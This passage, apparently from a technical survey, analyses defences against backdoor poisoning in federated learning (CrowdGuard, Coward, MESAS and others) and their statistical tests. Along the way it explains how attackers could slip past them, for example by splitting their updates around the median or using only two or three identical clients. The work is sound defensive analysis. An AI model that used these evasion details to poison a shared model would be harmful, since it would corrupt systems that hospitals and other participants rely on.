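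The same happened when every client held a single class. The filter caught no attackers and excluded no honest clients, as expected from the arithmetic above, and backdoor accuracy again fell to zero. Relying on clipping to remove backdoors is risky, since it barely weakened the backdoor of Krauß and Dmitrienko.

The label count also depends on the output layer. Rieger and colleagues tried to train a backdoor into a network-traffic model without changing that layer and failed even after 100,000 passes through the data. This result may not hold for image models, where attackers got past FoolsGold with a similar method.

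### CrowdGuard and the hidden layers

Testing a model on random noise cannot show how it treats real pictures. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) therefore sends every local model to every client, where it is inspected using the client's real data. The inspection looks at the hidden layers because an attacker tries to keep the final outputs on clean pictures normal. Training a model to recognise a trigger must still change some of its earlier neurons, and this may affect those neurons' outputs even when no trigger is present.

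One round of inspection goes as follows:

1. The server sends the local models to a secure enclave on each client, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read.
2. The enclave runs the client's own pictures through the global model and all the local models, and records the output of every layer.
3. For each picture and layer, it measures how far each local model's output lies from the global model's, using cosine distance and Euclidean distance separately.
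4. It compares that distance, $d_m$ for model $m$, with the distance $d_v$ for the inspecting client's own model, and calculates
$$h_m = \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{d_m}{d_v} - 1\right)\left(\frac{d_m}{d_v} - 1\right)^2 .$$
5. It averages $h_m$ over the pictures of each class, keeping classes and layers separate. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, then reduces each model to one number.
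6. It tests these numbers for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again.
7. Each client sends the server a vote on every model, and the server combines the votes.

A model scores 1 if its layer moved twice as far as the inspecting client's own, and 9 if it moved four times as far, because squaring magnifies large deviations. The inspecting client's data sets the scale, so if that client's own model moved unusually far, everyone else's scores shrink.

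In step 6, CrowdGuard compares the models above the median with those below it. Student's t-test checks whether the two groups' distances from the median have the same mean, Levene's test checks whether they have the same variance, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions. All three use a significance level of 0.01. Rieger and colleagues call Levene's test an F-test, which is properly the name of a different test for variances, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test a D-test. CrowdGuard then checks for individual outliers with a boxplot and the three-sigma rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. An alarm from any of the five checks triggers a removal.

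An honest model that never trained on cars may also have strange hidden outputs on car pictures, so the obvious test is to use clients with disjoint data. In the default experiment, nine of twenty clients were malicious and each client's data came from a single class. CrowdGuard removed all nine attackers and no honest clients. Krum kept only one model, which was poisoned, and FoolsGold wrongly excluded 91% of the honest clients. In another run, six honest clients and four attackers each held a different CIFAR-10 class, and CrowdGuard again made no mistakes. It also excluded no one from a round of twenty honest clients in which 40% had the same main class.

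Rieger and colleagues report the same perfect score for every other setting except the first round from a randomly initialised model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, including the poisoned ones, though the attack failed to implant the backdoor. The results table instead shows CrowdGuard rejecting every honest model.

The disjoint experiments are a severe test in one respect, because the clients have so little in common. But all the honest clients have equally narrow data, so the experiments don't cover a client with much narrower data than the others, such as a clinic with one rare disease among nineteen general hospitals.

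### Comparing representations

A server with some clean test images can inspect the local models itself. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) have the server run the same number of images from each class through every local model. For each model, the server then calculates the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of images.

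The resulting matrix shows which pictures the model treats as alike. Two pictures of cats should be close together, and a cat and a ship far apart. Five pictures from each of ten classes would give 1,225 distinct pairs, far fewer than the number of model parameters.

To compare two clients, the server lists the distances from each matrix in the same order and calculates one minus the correlation between the lists. Correlation ignores overall scale, so two models with the same relative distances between pictures count as similar even if all of one model's distances are twice as large. The server can also compare models with different architectures, because the size of the matrix doesn't depend on the architecture.

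The server then computes a local outlier factor for each client, which compares how tightly the client's nearest neighbours are packed with how close the client is to them. A value near 1 is ordinary, while a much larger value means the client sits outside a dense group. The server removes clients above a threshold and recalculates the factors for the rest, because a few attackers close together can make one another look normal until some of them are removed.

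Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 30 attack configurations on image and text classification, and report an average F1 score of 97.6%. With $TP$ attackers caught, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

That average is high, but on its own it is weak evidence about performance on skewed data, because twenty-nine perfect scores and one score of 28% would give the same figure.

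The method assumes that a backdoor changes the matrix more than honest differences in data do. This is plausible with balanced data, but under inter-client skew the honest differences may change it more. The test pictures carry no trigger, so a poisoned model is supposed to treat them normally. An honest client whose data contain no cats, however, may start to classify cats as dogs, which brings every cat in the matrix closer to every dog. Accuracy falls by a large amount during local training under inter-client skew, which suggests that many outputs do change.

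The mathematical guarantees depend on the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove that an honest client inside a dense cluster has an outlier factor between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $1+\epsilon$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within the cluster, after some smoothing. If skew raises that ratio to 3, the theorem guarantees only that the factor is between 1/3 and 3.

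Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold misses attackers when data differ across clients, so they add a second pass. The server takes as candidates the remaining clients whose average distance from the others is above the mean. If the candidates' distances average more than a preset value, their mean outlier factor becomes the new, lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues expect few false alarms, because malicious candidates should score much higher than honest ones. But if all the clients are honest and the first pass removes nobody, only the preset distance protects them. Once the candidates exceed it, at least one will be above the new threshold and be excluded, unless they all have the same factor. Skewed data make the candidates more likely to exceed that distance.

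### Provoking a response

The server can also change the global model before sending it out, then check how each client's training affects that change. BackdoorIndicator, the earliest such method in federated learning, relies on new backdoors tending to preserve older ones with the same target class. The server trains the global model to give random labels to a set of unrelated images, which it can collect without access to client data. Honest training should gradually erase those labels. If a returned model still gives many of the planted labels for some class, the server flags the update as a suspected backdoor targeting that class.

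Li and colleagues found that this goes wrong when a client's data is skewed. Neural networks often classify pictures confidently even when the pictures are unlike anything in their training data, and a model trained mostly on cars tends to label such pictures "car". It therefore matches nearly all of the server's "car" labels without having retained any of them from training. In a comparison of five clients from one round, honest clients exceeded the alarm threshold for some classes even when the server had planted no labels, and planting them led to more false alarms.

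Their own method, Coward, reverses the test. It relies on a new backdoor suppressing an earlier one that has a different trigger and target. The server first plants a harmless backdoor of its own, the watermark. It teaches the global model to give each kind of unrelated picture a fixed label, but to give a chosen watermark class whenever such a picture carries the server's trigger. After local training, the server checks whether the trigger still works. The watermark should survive an honest client's training, since that client has no reason to learn a new trigger, but an attacker's backdoor should overwrite it.

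A high score now counts in the client's favour, so confident answers to strange pictures no longer automatically cause a false alarm. The fixed labels also make those answers less erratic than random labels would. Li and colleagues report that, on standard benchmarks, their method misjudges fewer honest clients and detects backdoored updates better than earlier methods.

Skew could also make honest clients look like attackers. If the watermark class is "frog", an honest client with no frogs will steadily lower the frog score as it trains, which may erase the watermark. A client with mostly cars may answer "car" to an unrelated picture with or without the server's trigger. Choosing a watermark class that most clients hold would reduce the risk, but under inter-client skew the server cannot know which classes those are. The collision effect explains why an attacker is expected to erase the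 watermark, but honest training might erase it too, so the decisive comparison is between attackers and honest clients that lack the watermark class.

The server can also test a submitted model by unlearning, which means training a copy for a few steps to get clean pictures wrong. In a backdoored model, the path from the trigger to the attacker's class plays little part in classifying clean pictures, so it should survive while accuracy on those pictures falls. The model may then assign most pictures to the attacker's class, whereas an honest model trained on balanced data should spread its errors more evenly. But an honest model trained mostly on cars already leans towards one class, and it can easily get most other pictures wrong by calling everything a car. A collapse into one class is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless a direct comparison shows that models from honest clients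 with narrow data respond differently.

### What the probes cost

The methods differ in the inputs they need and in who has to handle the individual models:

| Method | Inputs | Where individual models are open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | Random noise | Server |
| CrowdGuard | Clients' private data | Enclaves on the server and the clients |
| Representational dissimilarity | Clean pictures from every class | Server |
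| Coward | Unrelated pictures, with and without a planted trigger | Server |

A local model can reveal something about its training data, so sending it to nineteen other clients would be a serious leak without the enclaves. Rieger and colleagues treat attacks on the enclaves as outside their scope, noting that known attacks extract less than 100 bytes a second, which is negligible compared with the size of a model. At that rate, stealing a ResNet-18 of about 44 megabytes would take five days, but stealing a 32-byte encryption key would take about a third of a second. They also mention that an attacker could steal keys to read the models in transit. The enclaves protect only the models' secrecy, so a malicious client can still produce a false vote by feeding its enclave false data.

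Running every model on every client takes computing power too. With twenty clients and 2,560 pictures each, CrowdGuard makes about a million passes through a network per round. The clients do this in parallel, and it took 29.5 seconds on average inside the enclaves. That is tolerable for hospitals with their own servers but less so for phones. Many phones also don't let outside developers use their enclaves. A random subset of clients could do the inspection, but it might not have an honest majority.

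Rare classes are a harder problem, because clean probe data may not contain them. If only one clinic treats a certain disease, the server's test set probably has no scans of it. Comparing representations then shows whatever the clinic's model has lost on common diseases but not what it has gained on the rare one. CrowdGuard uses the clients' data, but this doesn't solve the problem. The clinic has the right scans, but a CrowdGuard client reports its own model as honest without evaluating it, so all the informative votes on the clinic's model come from hospitals that have never seen the disease. Random noise used as probe data avoids this particular bias only because it represents no class.

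Finally, all four methods conflict with the usual cryptographic form of secure aggregation. In a common version, client $i$ adds a random mask $m_i$ to its update, and the masks sum to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (U_i + m_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i .$$

When clients mask their submissions, the server gets the correct sum, but each submission looks like noise, so the server can't read an individual output layer or run a local model. Rieger and colleagues leave a privacy-preserving version of DeepSight to future work. CrowdGuard replaces the masks with an enclave on the server, which opens the individual models, filters them and releases only the average. Clients then have to trust the maker of the processor instead of the server's operator.

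A detector can keep the masks if it tests only the combined model. In BaFFLe, an older method, clients check the new global model's answers on their own data and vote on whether to accept the model. In the test by Rieger and colleagues, attackers evaded BaFFLe by training their models to stay close to the global one, and backdoor accuracy reached 80%. Even when BaFFLe correctly detects an attack, it doesn't identify the attacker, so the server has to discard the whole round, including the honest updates.

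## Testing whether a round contains an attack

For every metric, the server now has one number per client, and with twenty clients it has twenty numbers that are never all equal. It has to decide whether their scatter looks like the work of honest clients alone. MESAS does this with four checks, which it runs on each metric separately. For one metric, the procedure is:

1. Find the median of the clients' values. With an even number of clients, this is the point halfway between the two middle ones.
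2. Put the values above the median in one list and the values below it in another, and replace each value with its distance from the median.
3. Compare the two lists with a t-test, Levene's test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. Return to the original values and look for any that lie more than three standard deviations from their mean.

An alarm from any of the four sends the metric to a clustering step, which chooses the clients to remove.

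Krauß and Dmitrienko assume that most clients are honest, so they treat the median as an honest value. If eleven of twenty clients are honest, the median can't lie above or below all the honest values, because only ten values lie on each side of it. Krauß and Dmitrienko expect honest values to scatter equally around the median, so the list of distances to values above it should resemble the list for values below it. Attackers who all push a metric in the same direction add large distances to only one list. CrowdGuard makes the same comparison on the outputs of hidden layers.

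### Three ways to compare two lists

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. Here the claim is that both lists come from the same distribution, so distances above the median behave like distances below it. The test then calculates a p-value, the chance of getting lists at least this different if the claim is true. If the p-value falls below the significance level, a threshold the defender chooses beforehand, the test raises an alarm. Krauß and Dmitrienko mistakenly write that a p-value is also called a significance level.

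The t-test looks only at averages. Its null hypothesis is that the two populations behind the lists have the same mean. NIST's *T TEST*, a manual page from the US standards institute, gives the statistic as

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of a list, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its length. The numerator is the gap between the averages, and the denominator estimates how large a gap chance alone would typically produce. With two lists of ten, chance alone takes $t$ beyond 2.1 in either direction about one time in twenty. NIST also gives a version that assumes equal variances and pools them. When the lists have equal lengths, as they do here, both versions give the same $t$, but the pooled one gives a smaller p-value if the variances actually differ.

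Levene's test can detect a difference in spread between two lists even when their averages are the same. For example, the distances 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 have the same average as 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.09, but the second list is more spread out. The null hypothesis of Levene's test is that the two populations have equal variances. The test measures how far each entry lies from the centre of its own list, then checks whether those deviations are larger on average in one list than in the other. The entries in MESAS are already distances from the overall median, so the test compares how much those distances vary.

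The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions of the two lists. For every cut-off, it calculates the share of each list that lies at or below it. The statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares, so it is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists whose ranges don't overlap. The test can detect any kind of difference between the distributions, but it usually needs more data than a test designed for one particular kind.

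### Nine attackers among twenty clients

Suppose eleven honest clients have values from 1.00 to 1.10 on some metric, and nine malicious clients have values from 1.50 to 1.58, both in steps of 0.01. The two middle values are 1.09 and 1.10, so the median is 1.095.

The lower list contains ten honest clients at distances from 0.005 to 0.095, with a mean of 0.05. The upper list contains the nine attackers, at distances from 0.405 to 0.485, and one honest client, whose value of 1.10 is just above the median. The mean of the upper list is 0.401. The standard deviations are 0.030 and 0.142, so

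$$t = \frac{0.401 - 0.050}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.142^2}{10} + \dfrac{0.030^2}{10}}} \approx 7.7 .$$

The pooled version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.0000004 and the other version about 0.00002.

For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the gap between the two lists is largest at a cut-off of 0.095. All ten lower distances are at or below it, but only one of the upper ten is, so $D = 0.9$. If the side of the median made no difference, every split of the twenty distances into two lists of ten would be equally likely. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 40 give a gap of 0.9 or more, so $p = 40/184{,}756$, or about 0.0002.

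That count is slightly off because the two middle clients are always equally far from the median, so both lists always start with the same number (0.005 here). SciPy's documentation for *ks_2samp*, a widely used Python implementation, describes the test as being for two independent samples, and these lists are not quite independent. Fixing the shared value and dealing out only the other eighteen distances gives 2 ways in 48,620, or about 0.00004. The usual calculation therefore understates the evidence in this example.

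Levene's test does not detect the attack. Its p-value is 0.36 using deviations from each list's median and 0.15 using deviations from the mean. Nine of the ten upper distances are tightly packed, and the standard deviation of 0.142 comes almost entirely from the one honest client among them. In this test, a single outlier provides little evidence of a larger variance.

The three-sigma rule also misses the attack. The mean of all twenty values is 1.27 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the rule accepts anything from about 0.53 to 2.01. The most extreme attacker is only 1.26 standard deviations from the mean. The nine attackers' values shift the mean towards them and increase the standard deviation, which widens the accepted range.

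Krauß and Dmitrienko specify the median as the dividing point between the two lists, but they say it is the mean when explaining an illustration of the test. A split at the mean would put all eleven honest clients in one list and all nine attackers in the other, which would raise $t$ to about 30 and $D$ to 1.

### The same numbers without an attacker

Now suppose that nobody in this round is malicious. The eleven clients with low values are general hospitals, and the nine with high values are children's hospitals, whose scans look different, so their models move further during training. The twenty numbers are the same as before, so the median, the lists and every p-value are also the same, including the t-test's 0.0000004.

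The test correctly detected that the values are lopsided, so this is not a false alarm in the statistical sense. Its null hypothesis is that distances above and below the median come from the same distribution, which is false in this federation. The null hypothesis does not concern attacks, so a smaller p-value would only be stronger evidence of lopsidedness.

The alarm raised by nine honest children's hospitals disappears if a tenth replaces one of the general hospitals. With ten values from 1.00 to 1.09 and ten from 1.50 to 1.59, the median is 1.295 and the two lists of distances from it are identical. All three comparisons then give a p-value of 1, even though the clients are as clearly divided as before.

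The tests can miss attackers for the same reason. Suppose four of the nine attackers have values from 0.60 to 0.63, below those of the eleven honest clients, and the other five have values from 1.50 to 1.54, above them. The p-values are then 0.61 for the t-test, 0.41 for Levene's test and 0.79 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and no value is more than 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. Every attacker's value is far from every honest client's, but the values in the round are nearly symmetric. To evade detection this way, the attackers would have to balance every metric their backdoor affects, which is much harder than balancing one.

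### When lopsidedness points to an attack

To treat asymmetry as evidence of an attack, a defender has to assume that honest clients are spread symmetrically around a common centre on every metric tested. Krauß and Dmitrienko make this assumption when they say that one would expect benign models to be spread equally around the median. If the assumption holds, marked asymmetry needs an explanation other than honest variation, most obviously an attack.

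The assumption is most plausible when the clients' data are IID. Honest updates then differ because each client drew different pictures and trained on them in a different order, and many small, independent influences like these tend to add up to a symmetric scatter. The assumption is also fairly plausible when every client has one main class, provided that no class moves the model much further than the others.

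Under inter-client skew, the test's reliability depends on the source of the skew. Krauß and Dmitrienko generate each client's data by flipping a coin to decide whether to keep each class, then drawing random shares for the classes that remain. They use the same procedure for every client, so it doesn't split the clients into two groups. Real federations often do have groups, because hospitals specialise, phone users write in different languages and factories buy different machines. An operator who knows about these groups can test each one separately, but the majority assumption must then hold within each group. A test on nine children's hospitals, for example, would tolerate at most four attackers.

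Coming from one recipe isn't enough, either, because a single distribution can be lopsided. MIN, the smallest change to any parameter, is likely to have this problem. If the parameter changes behave like independent draws with no gap around zero, then the smallest of millions of them follows an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Scaled to a mean of 1, an exponential distribution has a median of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The average distance from the median is

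$$1 \;\text{ above it,} \qquad 2\ln 2 - 1 \approx 0.39 \;\text{ below it.}$$

With twenty honest clients, a gap of this size gives a typical $t$ of about 1.9, close to 2.1, the value that chance would exceed one time in twenty. Real parameter changes aren't independent, so the actual figure will differ, but there is no reason to expect MIN to be symmetric. MAX probably has a long upper tail as well. COUNT is a better candidate for these tests because it sums millions of yes-or-no outcomes, and such totals tend to be symmetric. A defender can check each metric's symmetry before deployment by plotting it over rounds whose clients are known to be honest.

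### What the three-sigma rule catches

Krauß and Dmitrienko add the three-sigma rule because, they say, outliers don't much affect the three comparisons. The effect is indeed surprisingly small. Suppose nineteen clients are close together and one is at distance $M$ from the median, with $M$ so large that the other distances hardly matter. That client raises its list's mean by $M/10$, but it also raises the denominator of $t$ to $M/10$, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to $M$. So $t$ approaches 1 and goes no higher, however large $M$ becomes. Levene's test has the same ceiling, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic only reaches 0.1.

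The three-sigma rule behaves in the opposite way. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ clients share one extreme value and the rest share an ordinary one. Setting the ordinary value to 0 and the extreme one to 1 gives a mean of $k/n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. The extreme clients are then

$$\frac{1 - k/n}{\sqrt{k(n-k)}\,/\,n} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. This is at least 3 only if $n - k \ge 9k$, which means $k \le n/10$. Any scatter among the ordinary clients lowers the figure further. In a round of twenty, one outlier can reach 4.36 standard deviations, and two identical ones reach exactly 3, which is not outside the limit. In a round of ten, such as those in the *Coward* experiment, even a lone outlier can't exceed 3, so the rule never flags anyone.

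The three-sigma rule can catch a single outlier that the other tests miss. In a variation on the example, nineteen clients have values from 1.00 to 1.18 and one has 1.54. The median is still 1.095. The p-values are 0.41 for the t-test, 0.37 for Levene's test and 1 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so none of these comparisons flags the round. But the client at 1.54 is 3.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-sigma rule flags it.

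A client flagged by the three-sigma rule might be a lone attacker or an honest outlier, such as the only clinic in the network with a rare disease, and the rule does not distinguish between them. An attacker who controls several clients and sends similar updates from all of them will escape the rule, while the clinic is exposed because no other client sends updates like its own. Where attackers usually control several clients, a flagged value is therefore more likely to be honest than one might suppose.

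All four checks are weak when there are two or three outliers. The table below gives the limiting results for twenty clients when $k$ of them share a value very far above the rest. The t-test is the pooled version, and Levene's test uses deviations from the median.

| Outliers ($k$) | t-test, p | Levene, p | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, p | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
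| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.008 | near 0 | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 0.00000004 | 0.33 | 0.0002 | 1.11 |

At the usual 5% significance level, two or three identical attackers would get past every check, no matter how extreme their values. Levene's test works best with five outliers, when half the upper list is near the median and half is far away. It works poorly again with nine, when almost the whole upper list is far away together.

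Krauß and Dmitrienko kept the share of attackers as high as the majority assumption allows. They argue that this also tests lower shares, because MESAS removes malicious models gradually and repeats its tests on the remaining clients. That is right if the first pass removes, say, six of the nine attackers and the second has to find the other three. But if the first pass removes all nine, the experiment doesn't test how MESAS handles three. The table suggests that three would be harder to find than nine, at least on a single metric, so a defender should test lower shares separately.

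### Do tests adapt where thresholds do not?

Krauß and Dmitrienko claim that statistical tests are better than hard thresholds at recognising rounds without an attack, and let MESAS adapt to the application and its data. They are partly right, because all four checks depend only on the relative positions of the values and so aren't affected by a change of scale. Suppose that late in training every client's value has shrunk to a tenth, with honest clients between 0.100 and 0.110 and attackers between 0.150 and 0.158. A fixed cut-off of 1.3, which separated the two groups earlier, would now accept every client, while the t-test would still give 7.7.

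Tests also let the server remove nobody. Krum keeps one model out of twenty whether or not there is an attack, and a method that always splits the clients into two groups and drops the smaller one excludes honest clients in every clean round. MESAS starts clustering only after an alarm. This is an advantage over those methods, though a method that removes only clients above a threshold also removes nobody when no client exceeds it.

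Because the tests ignore scale, however, they can flag very small differences. Suppose the general hospitals have values from 1.000 to 1.010 and the children's hospitals from 1.050 to 1.058. The gap between the groups is now a tenth of what it was, but the p-values don't change, because the scatter within each group has shrunk by the same factor. According to SciPy's documentation page *Levene test for equal variances*, a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect. The server may therefore exclude nine hospitals over a difference too small to matter to the global model. A fixed threshold has other faults, but it would take the size of the difference into account.

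A threshold can also adapt to scale if the server applies it to FedMAST's standardised score, which is based on the median absolute deviation. In the example with nine attackers, that deviation is 0.09. The attackers score between 3.0 and 3.6, and no honest client scores above 0.8. A cut-off at 3 would flag all nine attackers and, unlike the t-test, identify them. It would also flag the lone client at 1.54, which scores 6.0. The example shows that the ability to adapt comes from measuring clients against one another, which a threshold can also do. One example with well-separated groups doesn't prove that the threshold is better in general, and the threshold would flag the nine children's hospitals just as readily.

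MESAS also relies on fixed thresholds, namely the three-sigma rule and the significance level. Krauß and Dmitrienko use different significance levels for different kinds of skew, and they describe the choice of level as the method's major limitation.

A round that raises no alarm can also contain an attack. MESAS stops filtering and averages the remaining updates once no test is significant, so in practice it treats a large p-value as evidence that those updates are clean. SciPy's documentation notes that Levene's test is not used to provide evidence for its null hypothesis. The same is true of the other two tests. A large p-value can mean that all the clients are honest, that the attackers have placed their updates on both sides of the median, or that there are only three attackers.

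## Setting the false alarm rate

If the significance level is too low, the server misses attacks, and if it is too high, the server raises alarms in rounds where every client is honest. Krauß and Dmitrienko use three levels in MESAS:

| Clients' data | Significance level |
|---|---|
| IID | 0.0001 |
| Skewed to a similar degree in every client | 0.001 |
| Inter-client skew | 0.03 |

The significance level for inter-client skew is 300 times the level for IID data, so the tests flag updates most readily where honest clients differ most. The higher level was probably chosen to catch attackers. Honest values scatter more widely under inter-client skew, so attackers stand out less and a level of 0.0001 would miss them. But the higher level also makes the tests more likely to wrongly flag honest clients with unusual data.

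To pick a row of the table, the server has to know what kind of skew the clients' data has, but it can't see that data. It could ask clients for their class counts, but attackers can lie about theirs, and the counts reveal private information. If the server guesses the kind of skew wrong, it will run MESAS at the wrong level. Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025) later built *Sibai*, which classifies updates with a Siamese network, which learns from a few examples to judge whether two inputs are alike. They report a higher F1 score than eight other defences. But a trained classifier's false alarm rate depends on how closely its training examples resemble the federation it protects.

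A wrong choice of level can hide a large attack. In the limiting case tabulated earlier, where several of twenty clients share a value very far above the rest, the t-test and Levene's test give these results for two to nine attackers:

| Level | Numbers of attackers that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5, 8, 9 |
| 0.001 | 5, 7, 8, 9 |
| 0.03 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

At the IID level, seven attackers pass no matter how far they are from the other clients, because the smallest p-value they can produce is 0.0002. Five attackers raise an alarm at every level, but only because of Levene's test. The table covers a single metric, and a backdoor that disturbs several metrics in different ways gives the tests more chances to detect it.

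### Too few clients for a small p-value

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a limit of its own. Its exact p-value is a share of the possible ways to divide the values into two lists, and the smallest share belongs to lists that don't overlap at all. With $m$ values in each list, only two divisions are that extreme, so

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2m}{m}} .$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.0079 for 10 values and 0.000011 for 20. The test needs at least 8 values in total to get below 0.03 (2/70, or 0.029), 14 to get below 0.001 (2/3,432, or 0.0006) and 18 to get below 0.0001 (2/48,620, or 0.00004).

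MESAS needs more clients than that when their count is even, because the two lists then share their smallest number and always overlap a little. The gap $D$ can't exceed $(m-1)/m$, and the usual formula gives a smallest p-value of

$$\frac{4m}{\binom{2m}{m}} .$$

A round with an even number of clients therefore needs at least 12, 18 or 22 of them for the three levels. In a round of twenty, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0002, so at the IID level of 0.0001 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't raise an alarm on the first pass, whatever the attackers send. Leaving the shared number out of both lists solves the problem, since two lists of nine can give a p-value as low as 0.00004. A round of nineteen doesn't have this problem because the middle client belongs to neither list.

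Later passes are even weaker because fewer clients remain. If MESAS removes nine attackers from twenty clients, eleven are left, with five on each side of the middle one. The smallest p-value the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can then produce is 0.0079, so it can raise an alarm only at the significance level used for inter-client skew.

The shared number limits the t-test too. In a round with an even number of clients, $t$ can't exceed $m-1$, and it reaches that value when all the other entries in one list are equally far from the median and the other list has no spread. With twenty clients the maximum is 9, which is enough to reach significance at any of the three levels. With ten it is 4, which gives a p-value of 0.0039. Levene's test has the same maximum for lists of five if it uses deviations from the medians, and the three-sigma rule never flags anyone in a round of ten. So at the two stricter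 levels, MESAS couldn't flag anyone in a round of ten clients. At 0.03 it could detect four attackers, but it would miss three identical ones, whose p-value would be 0.04.

### More than a thousand tests per round

A level of 0.03 means that one test, applied to one metric in an honest round, has a 3% chance of raising an alarm. MESAS applies many tests. If it treats each of the 62 parameter blocks of ResNet-18 as a layer, it has 378 metrics, and three tests on each give

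$$378 \times 3 = 1{,}134$$

p-values per pass. If all the null hypotheses are true and each test keeps exactly to its level, the expected number of false alarms at 0.03 is about 34. Counting the network as 18 layers instead gives 342 p-values and about 10 false alarms.

These figures don't require the tests to be independent. An expected number is a sum of probabilities, and the sum is the same whether the alarms come singly or together. What dependence changes is the chance that a round has any alarm at all:

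| Level | Expected false alarms | Chance of any, if all tests are independent | Chance of any, if all tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 34 | nearly 100% | 3% |

In the last column, at level 0.03, 97% of honest rounds have no alarms and the other 3% have all 1,134. Real metrics lie between this extreme and full independence. If the tests formed 21 independent groups of 54, with identical results within each group, 47% of honest rounds would have at least one alarm.

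The figure of 34 is somewhat too high for twenty clients because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value jumps from 0.012 to 0.052, and the shared number makes large gaps even rarer. The true chance of a false alarm at level 0.03 is about 0.6%, which reduces the expected total to about 25.

The three-sigma rule adds false alarms that changing the significance level cannot prevent. When twenty honest values follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one lies more than three standard deviations from their mean is between 1.0% and 1.6%, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the server uses. Over 378 metrics, this gives an average of four to six false alarms per round. At the IID level, almost all false alarms would come from this rule.

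Krauß and Dmitrienko report few wrongly excluded clients, which is hard to reconcile with dozens of false alarms per round. Their implementation may test fewer layers. Strong dependence among the tests could also leave most honest rounds with no alarm, and an alarm only starts the clustering that determines which clients are excluded. The results also depend on how many rounds include attackers. When nine of twenty clients are attackers, an alarm on the first pass is correct even if it comes from a metric that the backdoor did not affect. Rounds without attackers are therefore the proper check on the false alarm rate.

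### Corrections and the attacks they miss

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in an honest round to 3%, each test uses

$$\frac{0.03}{1{,}134} \approx 0.000026 .$$

This works under any form of dependence, provided the individual p-values are valid. But it means the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't raise an alarm in even rounds of fewer than 24 clients. In the limiting case above, the t-test would still detect eight or nine attackers but miss seven. The three-sigma rule needs a separate correction. If the honest values are normal, raising its limit to about 3.65 standard deviations would keep its false alarms to 3% of rounds, and a lone attacker could still exceed the new limit.

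Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.03/1{,}134$, the next with $0.03/1{,}133$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer metrics. The choice between them doesn't affect whether the round is judged to contain an attack, because both methods compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold.

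Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The idea suits genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes and can tolerate a few wrong ones. *Prognostic Biomarker Identification for Pancreatic Cancer* (2023) gives the rule in that setting. Sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, choose a target rate $q$, and find the largest $i$ for which

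$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q .$$

The rule then flags the $i$ smallest p-values. A backdoor that disturbs many metrics raises the threshold. If 100 of the 1,134 p-values are small enough, the threshold at $q = 0.03$ rises to 0.0026, a hundred times Bonferroni's. The rule then catches six attackers with a p-value of 0.0017, which Bonferroni would miss. A backdoor that disturbs one metric in one layer barely raises the threshold.

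The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, but nobody has shown that the MESAS metrics meet either condition. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence but divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M$, which is about 7.6 here. This would lower the threshold in the example to 0.00035, and the six attackers would pass again. Both versions also control errors among metrics rather than clients, so a single false alarm on a metric could lead the clustering step to exclude several honest hospitals.

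Resampling can make use of the dependence. Shuffling the clients' names would achieve nothing, because the tests ignore names, but the server can flip deviations from the median instead:

1. For each client, record how far it lies above or below the median on every metric.
2. Toss a coin for each client. On heads, reverse the signs of all that client's deviations together.
3. Run every test on the altered values and record the smallest p-value.
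4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and raise an alarm if the real round's smallest p-value is among the lowest 3% of those recorded.

Flipping all of a client's metrics together preserves the correlations between them. If the tests behaved like the 21 groups described above, the threshold would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.000026, which is low enough to control false alarms and high enough to detect seven attackers, but not six. The method assumes that honest deviations are symmetric, so it doesn't help with an asymmetric metric such as MIN. It also can't distinguish nine children's hospitals from nine attackers.

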